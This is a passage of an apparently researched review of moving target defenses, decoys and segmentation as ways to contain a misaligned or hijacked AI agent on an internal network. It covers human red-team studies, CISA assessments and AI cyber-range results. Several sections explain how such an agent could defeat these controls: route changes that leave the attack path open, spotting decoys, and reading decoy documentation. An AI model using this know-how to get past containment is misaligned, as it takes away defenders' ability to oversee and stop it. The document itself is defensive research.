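Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at random locations in memory when the program starts. Attackers often need to know those locations to exploit memory flaws. Windows, Linux, Android and iOS all use ASLR, and *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection* (Hamlet and Lamb, 2016) calls it the most notable of the few moving target defenses in wide use.

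*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) uses ASLR to illustrate three conditions that any such defence must meet. S is the part of a system that stays still, D is the part that moves, and T is the time an attack takes. H(D) measures how uncertain the attacker is about D, and I(X; Y) measures how much X reveals about Y.

```
Coverage:          I(D; S) = 0, and S alone is not enough for an attack
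Unpredictability:  H(D) is large
Timeliness:        I(D at time t0 + T; D at any time up to t0) = 0
```

The defender has to move everything that matters, choose from a large number of positions, and move after the attacker has looked but before the attacker acts. If one part stays fixed and is enough for an attack, moving the others is pointless. ASLR often fails on timing because the layout stays the same until the program restarts, so a location that leaks while the program is running remains correct. Hobson and colleagues consider poor timing the greatest flaw in existing techniques, since a defender usually can't tell when an attacker is looking.

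Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, found that changing the layout more often helps less than one would expect. It does nothing against attacks that avoid the randomised part or get the program itself to apply the secret transformation. It at most doubles the attacker's work against plain guessing, the same limit that applies to address shuffling. If the attacker can learn a location with one message and use it with the next, the layout has to change between the two, which adds too much overhead for most services.

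Scheduled changes help most against attacks with many steps. Suppose a four-byte secret key protects a program, and an attacker can confirm one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 1,024 guesses to find a fixed key. If the key changes after every m guesses, the attacker has to find all four bytes within one interval. The chance of that is C(m, 4)/256^4, where C(m, 4) is again the number of ways to choose four guesses from m.

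With a change after every 100 guesses, the attacker's chance of success is about 0.09% per interval, and an even chance takes about 76,000 guesses. With a change after every four guesses, it takes about 12 billion. Evans and colleagues report that changing such keys every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14% on average. At that rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 guesses a second gets 100 guesses between changes. The defence then lasts a little over a minute, compared with about a second for a fixed key.

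### Server software

Two programs that do the same job are unlikely to share all their flaws, so a defender can switch between them. Connell, Pham and Philip (2018), in *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses*, tested a website that switched at random among three web server programs. Only one, an old version of Apache, had the flaw the attack needed. They also tested address changes, and ran 500 scripted attacks at each setting. An attack took 28 seconds on average, including the scans.

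| Average time between changes | Attacks that succeeded, software changes only | Attacks that succeeded, address changes only |
|---|---|---|
| no changes | 100% | 100% |
| 120 seconds | 21% | 78% |
| 60 seconds | 19% | 64% |
| 30 seconds | 15% | 40% |
| 20 seconds | 12% | not tested |

When addresses and software both changed at their fastest rates, 2.2% of attacks succeeded. But each address change took the site offline for nearly ten seconds, so users could reach it only 68% of the time at that setting. Software changes alone never reduced availability below 96%. Connell and colleagues concluded that services prioritizing availability should change their software about every 30 seconds and keep their addresses fixed.

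Most of the benefit came from variety, because the vulnerable program was running only about a third of the time. Their formula for software changes separates this from the effect of speed:

```
success = e^(−t/μ) × (vulnerable programs / all programs) × availability
```

Here t is the length of the attack and μ is the average time between changes. With μ at 20 seconds, the formula predicts an 8% chance of success for a 28-second attack, somewhat below the observed 12%. For an attack ten times faster, it predicts 28%. A single attempt has at most a one in three chance of success, however fast the attacker is.

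Switching software protects less well against an attacker who keeps trying. If each independent attempt has a 12% chance of success, six attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of getting in. When Connell and colleagues put six such machines on the network and changed the software every 20 seconds on average, the attacker broke into at least one in 63 of 100 trials. A defender who knew about the flaw in Apache would also do better to remove Apache. Switching is meant for flaws that nobody has found yet, and running three programs instead of one gives an attacker more of those to find.

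*The INSuRE Project* (Sherman, Dark and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller student test in which a website switched between Apache and another server program at random intervals of 15 to 60 seconds. Under simulated attack, the site ran normally 76% of the time, compared with 13% without switching.

### Rebuilding machines

An image is a stored copy of a machine in a known state. Rebuilding the build server, B, from a clean image removes an agent that has taken it over, along with any programs the agent left there. The flaw that let the agent in remains unless somebody has fixed it in the image. Passwords the agent copied from B keep working unless the defender replaces them at the same time.

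Rebuilding machine A, where the agent runs, does less. It deletes notes and tools the agent has saved, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. It may also delete a planted instruction if the instruction was in a file on A and not in an email the agent will read again. But the rebuild reinstalls the agent with the same model, so a misaligned agent comes back with the same goals.

Rebuilding can also interrupt work. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, which replaced its virtual machines in turn, was unavailable for about 11 seconds in each cycle. The paper tests changing network routes instead.

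### Routes: the MTD-Playground test

Route randomisation changes the path that traffic takes between machines without changing the machines or their addresses. Farhad and colleagues built a small company network in software, with four switches under a central controller. An outside attacker tries to reach a public web server, then an internal application server, and finally a database, from which it copies data. A client machine supplies legitimate traffic, and a firewall restricts traffic into and out of the network.

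They ran three attacks on this network. In the first, the attacker exploits a flaw to run commands on the web server and works inward from there. In the second, the attacker gets the web server to forward requests to the application server, which trusts it. This transitive path saves the attacker one round of scanning. In the third, the attacker logs in to the web server with stolen credentials.

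The controller picked a new route at random every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. This time between changes is the mutation interval. Farhad and colleagues report the following success rates:

| Mutation interval | Commands on the web server | Forwarded requests | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| no changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 4% | 20% | 16% |
| 20 seconds | 36% | 60% | 49% |
| 30 seconds | 54% | 73% | 64% |

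At 10 seconds, the time to complete an attack rose from 43–63 seconds to 160–311 seconds.

The controller's processor use rose from 7.6% to 14.9% at the 10-second interval, and its memory use from 21% to 37%. Delays between the web server and the application server rose from 1.9 to 4.7 milliseconds, while delays between the application server and the database fell. No connection failed in ten runs. Data also moved up to 31% faster. Farhad and colleagues attribute this to more direct forwarding rules that the controller installed along with the random routes, and a network could use those rules without randomising anything.

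They summarise the overhead as 4.9%, but that figure uses only the measurements from the 30-second interval. They recommend a 10-second interval, for which the same calculation gives about 23%.

### A success rate from a formula

Farhad and colleagues carried out the attacks with real traffic and measured scan times, delays and copying times. They did not get the success rates by counting successful attacks. Their appendix explains that the rates come from a formula for reconnaissance accuracy (RA), the chance that what the attacker has learned is still valid when the attacker uses it:

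```
RA = max(0, (T − t)/T)
```

T is the mutation interval, and t is the time the attacker needs to scan and break in. An attack that starts at a random moment finishes before the next change only if it starts in the first T − t seconds of the interval, so its probability of success, RA, is (T − t)/T. An attack with two such stages succeeds with probability RA². Farhad and colleagues assume three seconds for scanning and five for breaking in, so t is 8 seconds. If T is 10 seconds, RA is 0.2 and a two-stage attack succeeds with probability 0.04.

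The formula assumes that attacks always fail when the route changes, which a count would have tested. Its result also depends heavily on t, and the measured scans mostly took 15 to 21 seconds, not three. With a 20-second scan, t would be 25, and the formula would give 0% at intervals of 10 and 20 seconds and 3% at 30.

A faster attacker changes the result in the other direction:

| Mutation interval | Two stages, t = 8 seconds | Two stages, t = 0.8 seconds |
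|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 36% | 92% |
| 30 seconds | 54% | 95% |

The defender would have to change routes every second to hold the faster attacker to 4%. The fastest attacker that Farhad and colleagues considered took three seconds in one scenario and five in the others. Software can act on a scan result as soon as it arrives, so an AI attacker might be much faster.

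A 4% chance of success is low only for a single attempt. If attempts are independent, 17 of them give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt has two stages of eight seconds, so 17 attempts take about four and a half minutes at most. Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues (2016) use a more useful measure in *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games*, which relates the chance of success to the time and money the attacker spends.

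### Would a new route stop an attacker?

A route change alone would probably not stop any of the three attacks. The application server keeps its address, its open ports and its flaws. The website needs the network to keep delivering traffic from the web server to the application server, and an attacker who controls the web server can send traffic along the same route. By Hobson and colleagues' definition, route randomisation has no coverage against such an attacker, because the parts it leaves unchanged are enough for the attack.

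In the measurements, changing routes every 10 seconds slowed the copying of data but did not stop it. The copying took 13 to 15 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds on fixed routes. Changing routes is more useful against someone who is listening on a particular link or wants to flood it.

In the report's six-node network, an agent on A that may contact B doesn't need to know the route. The switches find it.

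### When to move

A defender can move at fixed intervals, at random times, or when something suspicious happens. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this choice as a game between a defender and an attacker who both want to control one resource, such as a password or a virtual machine. Either player can take control at any time, but each move has a cost. Players can see who is in control only by moving. A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

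In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender moves every d hours and the attacker every a hours, with a at least as large as d. Each takeover then lasts d/2 hours on average, so the attacker is in control d/(2a) of the time. If the defender rebuilds a machine every hour and the attacker breaks in every four hours, the attacker controls it 12.5% of the time. If the attacker instead breaks in every six minutes, a is smaller than d, so the defender is in control a/(2d) of the time, or 5%, and the attacker 95%.

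By the same arithmetic, if a takeover costs as much as six hours of control are worth, an attacker should give up against a defender who rebuilds more often than every 12 hours. If AI cuts that cost to a tenth, the defender has to rebuild more often than every 72 minutes to deter the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make their own moves cheap, and see virtual machines as a promising way to do so.

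Fixed intervals work well against an attacker who learns nothing during the game, but badly against one who finds out when the defender last moved, because that attacker can take over right after each move and keep control until the next. The defender can instead draw the waiting times from an exponential distribution. A move is then equally likely in every second, however long ago the last one was, so knowing when the last move happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Connell and colleagues timed their changes this way.

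Triggered changes add less overhead, because the defender moves only when there seems to be reason to. For example, a program might change its memory layout after every crash, since an attacker's wrong guesses often cause crashes. Evans and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker may avoid the trigger, and they favour a mixture of timed and triggered changes. Moving at the wrong rate can even do harm. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell found settings in their models that made the protected resource less secure.

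FlipIt rewards time in control, so it fits an attacker who wants to spy for months better than an agent that may need only a few seconds of control to copy the database, D. A later version, *BG-FlipIn* (2025), adds insiders, and *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes a version with several resources, in which the attacker has to hold all of them. The path from A to D is similar because the agent needs both B and the code repository, C, so frequent rebuilds of either one would interrupt it. But rebuilds don't remove access that the agent has been given for its work.

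### Movement compared with decoys

A decoy is a fake machine, service or credential that has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (Reti, Elzer and colleagues, 2023) compared how well decoys and address changes worked against three scripted attackers. A careful attacker scanned every machine before choosing a target, a standard one scanned and attacked one machine at a time, and an aggressive one tried attacks without examining the machines first.

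In a network of ten ordinary machines, two decoys cut the standard attacker's chance of success from 77% to 34%. Address changes hurt the careful attacker most. When addresses changed every 25 steps, it never won, because its survey of the network was out of date before it could act. The standard attacker, which moved quickly from scan to attack, did best against address changes. The more decoys there were, the less it mattered how often addresses changed.

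The simulation favours decoys, because an attacker who breaks into one loses immediately. In a real network, somebody has to notice the alarm and cut the attacker off. Reti and colleagues also give contradictory figures for address changes alone, so the size of the decoys' advantage is unclear. Decoys also did better than address shuffling in another model, summarised by Hamlet and Lamb, where combining the two worked best.

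One reason to combine decoys with address changes is that attackers eventually recognise decoys and avoid their addresses. In *Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense*, Clark, Sun and Poovendran look for the best time to give real machines and decoys new addresses, given that each change breaks connections.

Decoys are useful for containing agents partly because an agent that keeps to its task has no reason to touch one. They therefore don't disturb legitimate work, and contact with one is a warning sign however fast the agent is. But they don't help detect an agent that does harm only through the services it is allowed to use.

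### Why few organisations use it

Hamlet and Lamb suspect that most moving target defenses failed to catch on because they break things that users and administrators depend on, as well as what attackers depend on. They suggest looking for changes that affect only what attackers need. ASLR comes close, since few users care where a program keeps its code. Such changes are much harder to find for an AI agent, because it needs the same names, connections and logins for its legitimate work as it would for an attack.

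Variety also makes maintenance harder. If every user runs a slightly different version of a program, developers struggle to reproduce the errors users report. Buyers have also had little evidence of how much computing load these defenses add. Farhad and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies of moving networks and found that all discussed the load on the controller, but none reported its processor or memory use.

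*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists four current obstacles to moving target defense. Changes often have to happen within seconds, too fast for people to manage. Few people have the necessary expertise. A design for one system rarely works for another. Nobody has a practical algorithm for deciding what to change, how often and at what cost.

They suggest that AI agents could remove these obstacles by analysing a system, producing variants of its software and scheduling the changes. That might reduce the effort of each change enough for defenders to follow the advice in FlipIt. But the scheduling agent would have access to the timing of the changes and the new layout, so the defender would have to keep it separate from the agents the changes are meant to contain.

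## What tests with human attackers show

Most figures on moving target defense come from formulas, simulations and scripts. Researchers and government agencies have also hired human attackers, who notice things and change their plans, to attack defended networks.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a network with or without a defence, because the defence then probably explains any large difference in results. Red-team assessments of real organisations are more realistic, but there is no identical organisation to compare with. Public hacking contests are weaker evidence because the organisers don't control who enters or how hard they try. A replayed script can't react when something fails, so it hardly counts as a test of human attackers, even when researchers call it a red team.

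The controlled experiments mostly tested decoys and other deception. They say little about hidden services or changing addresses.

### How decoys work

A simple decoy responds to scans as an ordinary Windows or Linux machine would, but there is nothing behind it to break into. A honeytoken is fake data, such as a password left in a file, that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) contrasts both with honeypots, elaborate fake systems that let attackers in so defenders can study them. Many organisations cannot afford to build and maintain honeypots, but decoys and honeytokens are cheap.

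Decoys add false entries to what an agent can discover but don't change what it can reach. Suppose an agent on machine A is looking for the code repository, C, among nine decoys that look just like it. The agent has a one in ten chance of trying C first, and any other choice raises an alarm. The decoys don't help if the agent already knows C's name from its task description, because it doesn't need to search.

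A decoy also has to attract attackers. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes enticing decoys, which look valuable, from conspicuous ones, which are just easy to find.

### The Tularosa study

In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) describe what was, to their knowledge, the largest experiment of its kind with professional red-teamers. The participants had worked in cyber security for eight years on average. Each spent a day alone attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. They started from a machine inside the network, as an AI agent would, and had to find out as much as possible about valuable targets without endangering later operations.

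The researchers added 50 decoys to some copies of the network, and some participants read the sentence "There may be deception on the network." This gave four groups, including one that read the warning but had no decoys.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 of the 139 participants:

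| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average detected attempts to use one well-known Windows flaw on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Average successful exploits that participants reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| People who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Participants on networks with decoys aimed 29% fewer commands at real machines, and sent those machines 25% less data, than participants on networks without decoys. Of the participants with decoys, 10% copied out valuable files, compared with 21% of those without. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

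The most useful result for containment is that every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. A defender who responded quickly could have cut them all off in time. But nobody was defending the network, so the study did not test whether a real security team would have noticed the alarms and acted.

On networks with decoys, 52% of the commands that named an address named a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so random choice would have given about the same figure. The decoys seem to have worked mainly because there were so many of them. In an earlier pilot with one three-person team, decoys made up 19% of the machines but received 83% of the team's exploits, according to Ferguson-Walter. The team had concentrated on the machines that looked most vulnerable.

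The smaller effects warrant caution. The 2021 paper reports averages and p-values but no standardised effect sizes, and it leaves out most non-significant comparisons. With so many measures, a few differences probably arose by chance. The paper also contains numerical errors. It gives an average of 1.4 reported exploits for the two decoy groups together, which is impossible if the groups averaged 2.3 and 1.9. It also gives p = 0.0034 for a difference in the use of a stolen administrator account, but the printed test statistic implies about 0.034.

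The conditions also differed from real attacks. Over half the participants said a typical job takes them a week or more, and over 70% usually work in teams. Working alone for a single day may have made them hastier and easier to catch. But the decoys were basic, and better ones might have had a larger effect.

### Telling attackers about the decoys

The Tularosa study is good evidence that decoys can still work when attackers have been warned about deception. The group that faced decoys and had been told about deception made the least progress on several measures. Many security specialists had assumed that deception works only if attackers don't know about it.

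The evidence that the warning itself slowed attackers is weaker. Warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to aim the most popular attack tool at a real machine, compared with 129 minutes for unwarned participants, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Warned participants touched a decoy sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think this is because they went looking for the deception. Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the warned participants made less progress, and found no evidence that the warning led them to avoid logging in to decoys.

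When a network had no decoys, telling attackers about deception had no statistically significant effect on their attacks. Some still blamed deception for their failures, and one reported that "This network was filled with deception".

In the last of the pilot's four exercises, the attacking team received the decoy system's user guide beforehand and avoided detection, but only by using older and slower methods. An agent that can read internal documentation may have the same advantage, so a defender should keep the list of decoys and the user guide where the agent can't read them.

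### Later experiments

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) tested deception placed on the machines themselves. The 59 participants worked for a technology company, and 73% had no red-team experience. They received passwords and a starting machine inside a small network, and had to copy a list of running programs from another machine.

Software called Moonraker intercepted certain commands from 29 of the participants and returned false results. It listed two machines that did not exist, reported failed connections as successful, delayed scheduled jobs by five minutes and corrupted a copied file. Of the 30 participants who faced no deception, 63% completed the task. Significantly fewer of the deceived participants completed it, and those who did took an average of 106 minutes, compared with 76 minutes without deception, even after the researchers subtracted the five-minute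 delay. Seven more deceived participants reached the last step without completing the task properly and may have believed they had succeeded.

The deception had a clear effect, but the organisers favoured it by barring some tools that Moonraker could not intercept. One supporting result is also doubtful. The share of successful commands fell from 67% to 55%, which the paper reports as significant (p = 0.013), but its test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.17.

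Kahlhofer and colleagues used a questionnaire instead of a live network. They showed 47 people text that an attacker might see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants marked the lines they would try to exploit and the lines they thought were traps. Deception reduced the chance of finding a real weakness by about 22% on average.

This method lets researchers compare many decoys without building any. The study covered 25 deception techniques and 19 real weaknesses. But marking a line takes no effort and sets off no alarm, and participants never learned whether an exploit had worked. The 22% figure therefore measures where people direct their attention, and defenders should not expect 22% fewer break-ins.

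### Moving targets and human attackers

Tests with human attackers provide much less evidence on moving target defense. In *Dynamic approaches to thwart adversary intelligence gathering*, Kewley, Fink and colleagues (2001) report two early tests of a system that changed addresses and ports. One aimed to disrupt eavesdropping and the other to make intruders easier to detect. They call both tests successful, but neither aimed to stop lateral movement.

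A later test involved white-hat hackers, who look for weaknesses with the owner's permission. In *Multi-dimensional host identity anonymization for defeating skilled attackers*, Jafarian, Niakanlahiji and colleagues (2016) argue that changing addresses slows naive attackers but is ineffective against skilled humans. A skilled attacker can recognise a machine at its new address by its fingerprint, the combination of software and behaviour that distinguishes it from others. The concession is notable because the team included all three researchers who had proposed random host mutation four years earlier.

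Their system, HIDE, therefore changes fingerprints as well as addresses and adds honeypots with convincing content. They report that it made reconnaissance significantly harder even for highly skilled attackers. According to Shade and colleagues, six experts took part. That is too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, especially since the hackers also had to test competing designs. The result supports combining movement with decoys but gives little reason to rely on movement alone.

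*Empirical Assessment of Network-based Moving Target Defense Approaches* (Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias, 2016) describes a "red team assessment" of a defence that changes addresses. The researchers built a virtual company network and replayed a scripted attack, based on real ones, with and without the defence, so no red team reacted to it. The attack completed every step they tested when the defence was off. When it was on, the scan failed, but the attack still took over its first machine.

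They rated the remaining steps, including the theft of data, as "partially thwarted", which they define as meaning that the defence would stop the step if additional information were provided. The rating is therefore not a measured success. The system allowed connections only between approved pairs of machines and blocked those between workstations. Much of the protection may have come from this allowlist, which would work just as well with fixed addresses.

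Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that a live attacker would have responded to setbacks. They also placed their attacker mainly outside the network and warn that an insider might get markedly different results. The test therefore provides little evidence about an agent that starts on A.

### CISA's assessments of real organisations

CISA has published detailed accounts of some of its red team assessments. These accounts are the most realistic evidence on segmentation here, because the networks had real users, old software and years of accumulated exceptions.

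*CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (CISA, 2023) describes a 2022 test of a large critical infrastructure organisation with mature security. The red team moved between several sites and reached systems next to the organisation's most sensitive ones. Multifactor authentication kept the team out of one sensitive system. CISA says the team had a workable plan for another but ran out of time.

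In early 2023, a team attacked a federal agency without notice. It took over one section of the network but could not enter the Windows section because it had no valid credentials there. The team then got in by a separate route, deceiving an employee, and found unprotected administrator passwords that gave it control of the entire Windows section. From there it also reached other organisations that the agency's network trusted. CISA reports that the agency's defenders noticed none of this during the first phase, even when a fault in the team's software sent out 8 gigabytes of data in one afternoon.

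The boundary between the two sections was weaker than it had looked because it depended on credentials. Once the team had Windows credentials, it showed that it could cross undetected. The agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra restrictions on who could connect to them. An identity management system blocked some common ways of misusing credentials, but some powerful accounts were never enrolled in it.

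CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a third assessment, lasting about three months, of a critical infrastructure organisation that had not properly separated its public-facing servers from its internal network. About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled the central login system for the organisation's Windows machines. Most of the Linux machines couldn't connect to the internet directly, but the team sent its traffic out through an internal proxy. This is the same kind of transitive path as the one through P in the six-node network.

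The team found no path to the network containing that organisation's industrial equipment, although it could alter data from the equipment. Over several weeks, the defenders removed the team from all but four machines, which delayed its access to many sensitive systems. They later agreed to stand down so that the assessment could continue.

In all three cases, getting past one weak boundary did not give the team full access, but it usually gave them time to look for another route. The cases can't show how much segmentation reduces lateral movement, because CISA did not attack the same network with better segmentation. A team's failure to find a path in three months also doesn't prove that no path exists.

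### Contests and claims about zero trust

The Cloud Security Alliance's public contests invited people to attack systems protected by a software-defined perimeter. If entrants without a valid key fail, that is evidence that the perimeter keeps strangers out. But we can infer little from it about an agent on A, which may already be able to use a key. Giving entrants the protected server's address would make their task easier, but it would not put them in the agent's position.

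A more relevant contest would give each entrant a machine inside the network and a key for one service, and ask them to reach a different service. The organisers could run it with and without microsegmentation and record how many entrants succeeded, how long they took and how many set off an alarm.

Claims that zero trust reduces break-ins need a similar comparison. The GAO's review of federal agencies covered their plans, not break-ins. A survey of security managers measures what they believe or have bought. If a vendor advertises a percentage reduction, a buyer needs to know what the vendor counted, on how many networks, and what else changed. Companies that adopt zero trust may also install updates promptly and employ more security staff.

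### Effects that depend on human traits

Several effects came from the participants' reactions. In the Tularosa study, the group that faced decoys without being told about deception saw 3,015 failure messages from one exploit, while each of the other groups saw about 1,100. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that people kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. Participants who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated, according to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021). Frustration and fatigue make people work less effectively, and some give up.

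A defender can't assume that an AI agent will be discouraged in the same way. It may still waste effort. In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) found that attackers based on language models used 88–92% of their commands on decoy machines. But wasted time matters less for an agent that can work around the clock. A 46-minute delay takes up a large part of a red-teamer's day, while an agent could make up for it overnight.

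Fear of being caught is harder to assess, because the Tularosa participants faced no consequences for setting off alarms. Real criminals risk prison, so they might be more cautious. A hijacked agent risks nothing itself, and the attacker who controls it may be in another country. A misaligned agent might avoid suspicious machines if it expects the defender to shut it down, but it might ignore the risk.

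Alarms don't depend on the attacker's state of mind, so a decoy detects contact from a script as reliably as from a tired person. Missing credentials and blocked connections also stop both, unless the attacker finds another route. Moonraker's false replies depend only partly on the attacker's state of mind, because a corrupted file is useless to anyone who doesn't check it. Participants who did check could copy the file again, and an agent can easily check every file it copies.

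## What tests with AI attackers show

AI agents can now break into well-defended test networks without human help. Researchers have measured this ability more thoroughly than they have measured any defence against it, and most tests of defences involve decoys.

### How far agents get in test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and records how far AI models get in them. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and lacks the weak path that those ranges contained for models to find.

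AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed. The next table compares these results with those from two earlier ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

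| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI reported the first completed run of The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, in April 2026. About eight months later, agents could reliably complete attacks on a hardened one. Attacks have also become faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These totals cover whole attacks, so they don't show how many seconds passed between finding a machine and using it, which the timing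 calculation for moving target defense depends on.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would probably do worse. The results without safeguards are more relevant to containment, because a defender has to plan for an agent that is already trying to do harm. A bigger limitation is that AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Scores on those ranges show whether an agent could find a way through when nobody was trying to stop it.

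Real systems are still harder than most test networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes challenges built on real software without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can either produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

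Outside attackers may soon have similar tools. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, according to an AISI analysis summarised in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautions that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability. Attackers already do a lot with cheaper models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, though the agency says none of the weaknesses involved were new.

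### The software around the model

An agent's success also depends on the software that turns the model's output into commands. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, all with known types of flaws. An attack counted as a success if it captured at least one critical machine or set of data. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks when it typed its own commands, and in 37 when it chose broad tasks and Incalmo's specialised programs carried them out. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

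Incalmo first appeared in January 2025, and these figures come from a later revision. They are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but they still matter for anyone testing a defence. Even the smaller Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the networks with Incalmo's help, so a defence that holds against a model typing commands by itself may fail against the same model with better tools.

Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a small, segmented Windows network with two tasks that required lateral movement. The agents did best when they followed a plan written by an expert, but they often failed even then. Mamun and colleagues largely blame badly formed commands, an unstable test environment and mistakes in handling credentials. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the failures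 are weak evidence of whether the segments provided any protection.

### Decoys against Claude 3.7 Sonnet

One of the few direct tests of a network defence against an AI attacker used Perry, a decoy-testing system from the research group behind Incalmo. Singer and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, ten attempts to steal data under each of four conditions. "Static" decoys stay as the defender placed them. The "layered" strategy combines decoy machines with decoy credentials. In the "stateful" strategy, the defender also restores any machine that touches a decoy to a clean state.

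| Defence | Runs in which the model stole data | Commands sent to decoys |
|---|---|---|
| no decoys | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| static decoys | 0 of 10 | 92% |
| layered decoys | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| stateful decoys | 0 of 10 | 88% |

The effect on wasted commands is large and consistent, but the difference in thefts could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.47 for two thefts in ten runs against none in ten. Pooling the three decoy conditions gives two in ten against none in thirty, with a p-value of about 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

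The model was also a weak attacker. It typed its own commands, a setup that did very badly in the Incalmo tests, and it failed in eight of ten runs even without decoys. Perry's scripted attackers better indicate what a competent attacker would do. In a simulated network based on the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, two scripts reached all their goals without decoys and still reached 86% and 99% of them with layered decoys. When the defender added software that watched each machine closely for contact with decoys, the figures fell to 3% and zero. Static decoys delayed scripted attackers but seldom stopped them, and every strategy that did stop them reacted to the attacker's actions. Current models are probably closer in ability to the scripts than to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

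Prior knowledge also made decoys less useful. The layered strategy delayed one script by 49%, but it delayed a script that knew the network's layout by only 2.5%. An agent that can read internal documentation is more like the second script. Singer and colleagues found that leaking a false map slowed such an attacker by 54.5% on average in another simulated network. A defender could try this against an agent, but the false entries would have to cover only machines the agent never needs, or they would disrupt its legitimate work.

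*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) used a language model as an automated defender in Perry, where it contained 13 of 18 attacks. In four of the other five trials, the software rejected the model's malformed report, and in the fifth the model chose not to act. The attacker was a script, so the results don't show how well the defender would do against an AI that adapts.

Agents can also change their approach when they notice signs of deception, as Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues report in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026).

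### Moving the attacker to a copy

Most decoys leave the real system within reach, so the defence works only while the attacker prefers the bait. In November 2026, a team at Soongsil University in South Korea published a test of a different arrangement. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, protected web applications in three steps:

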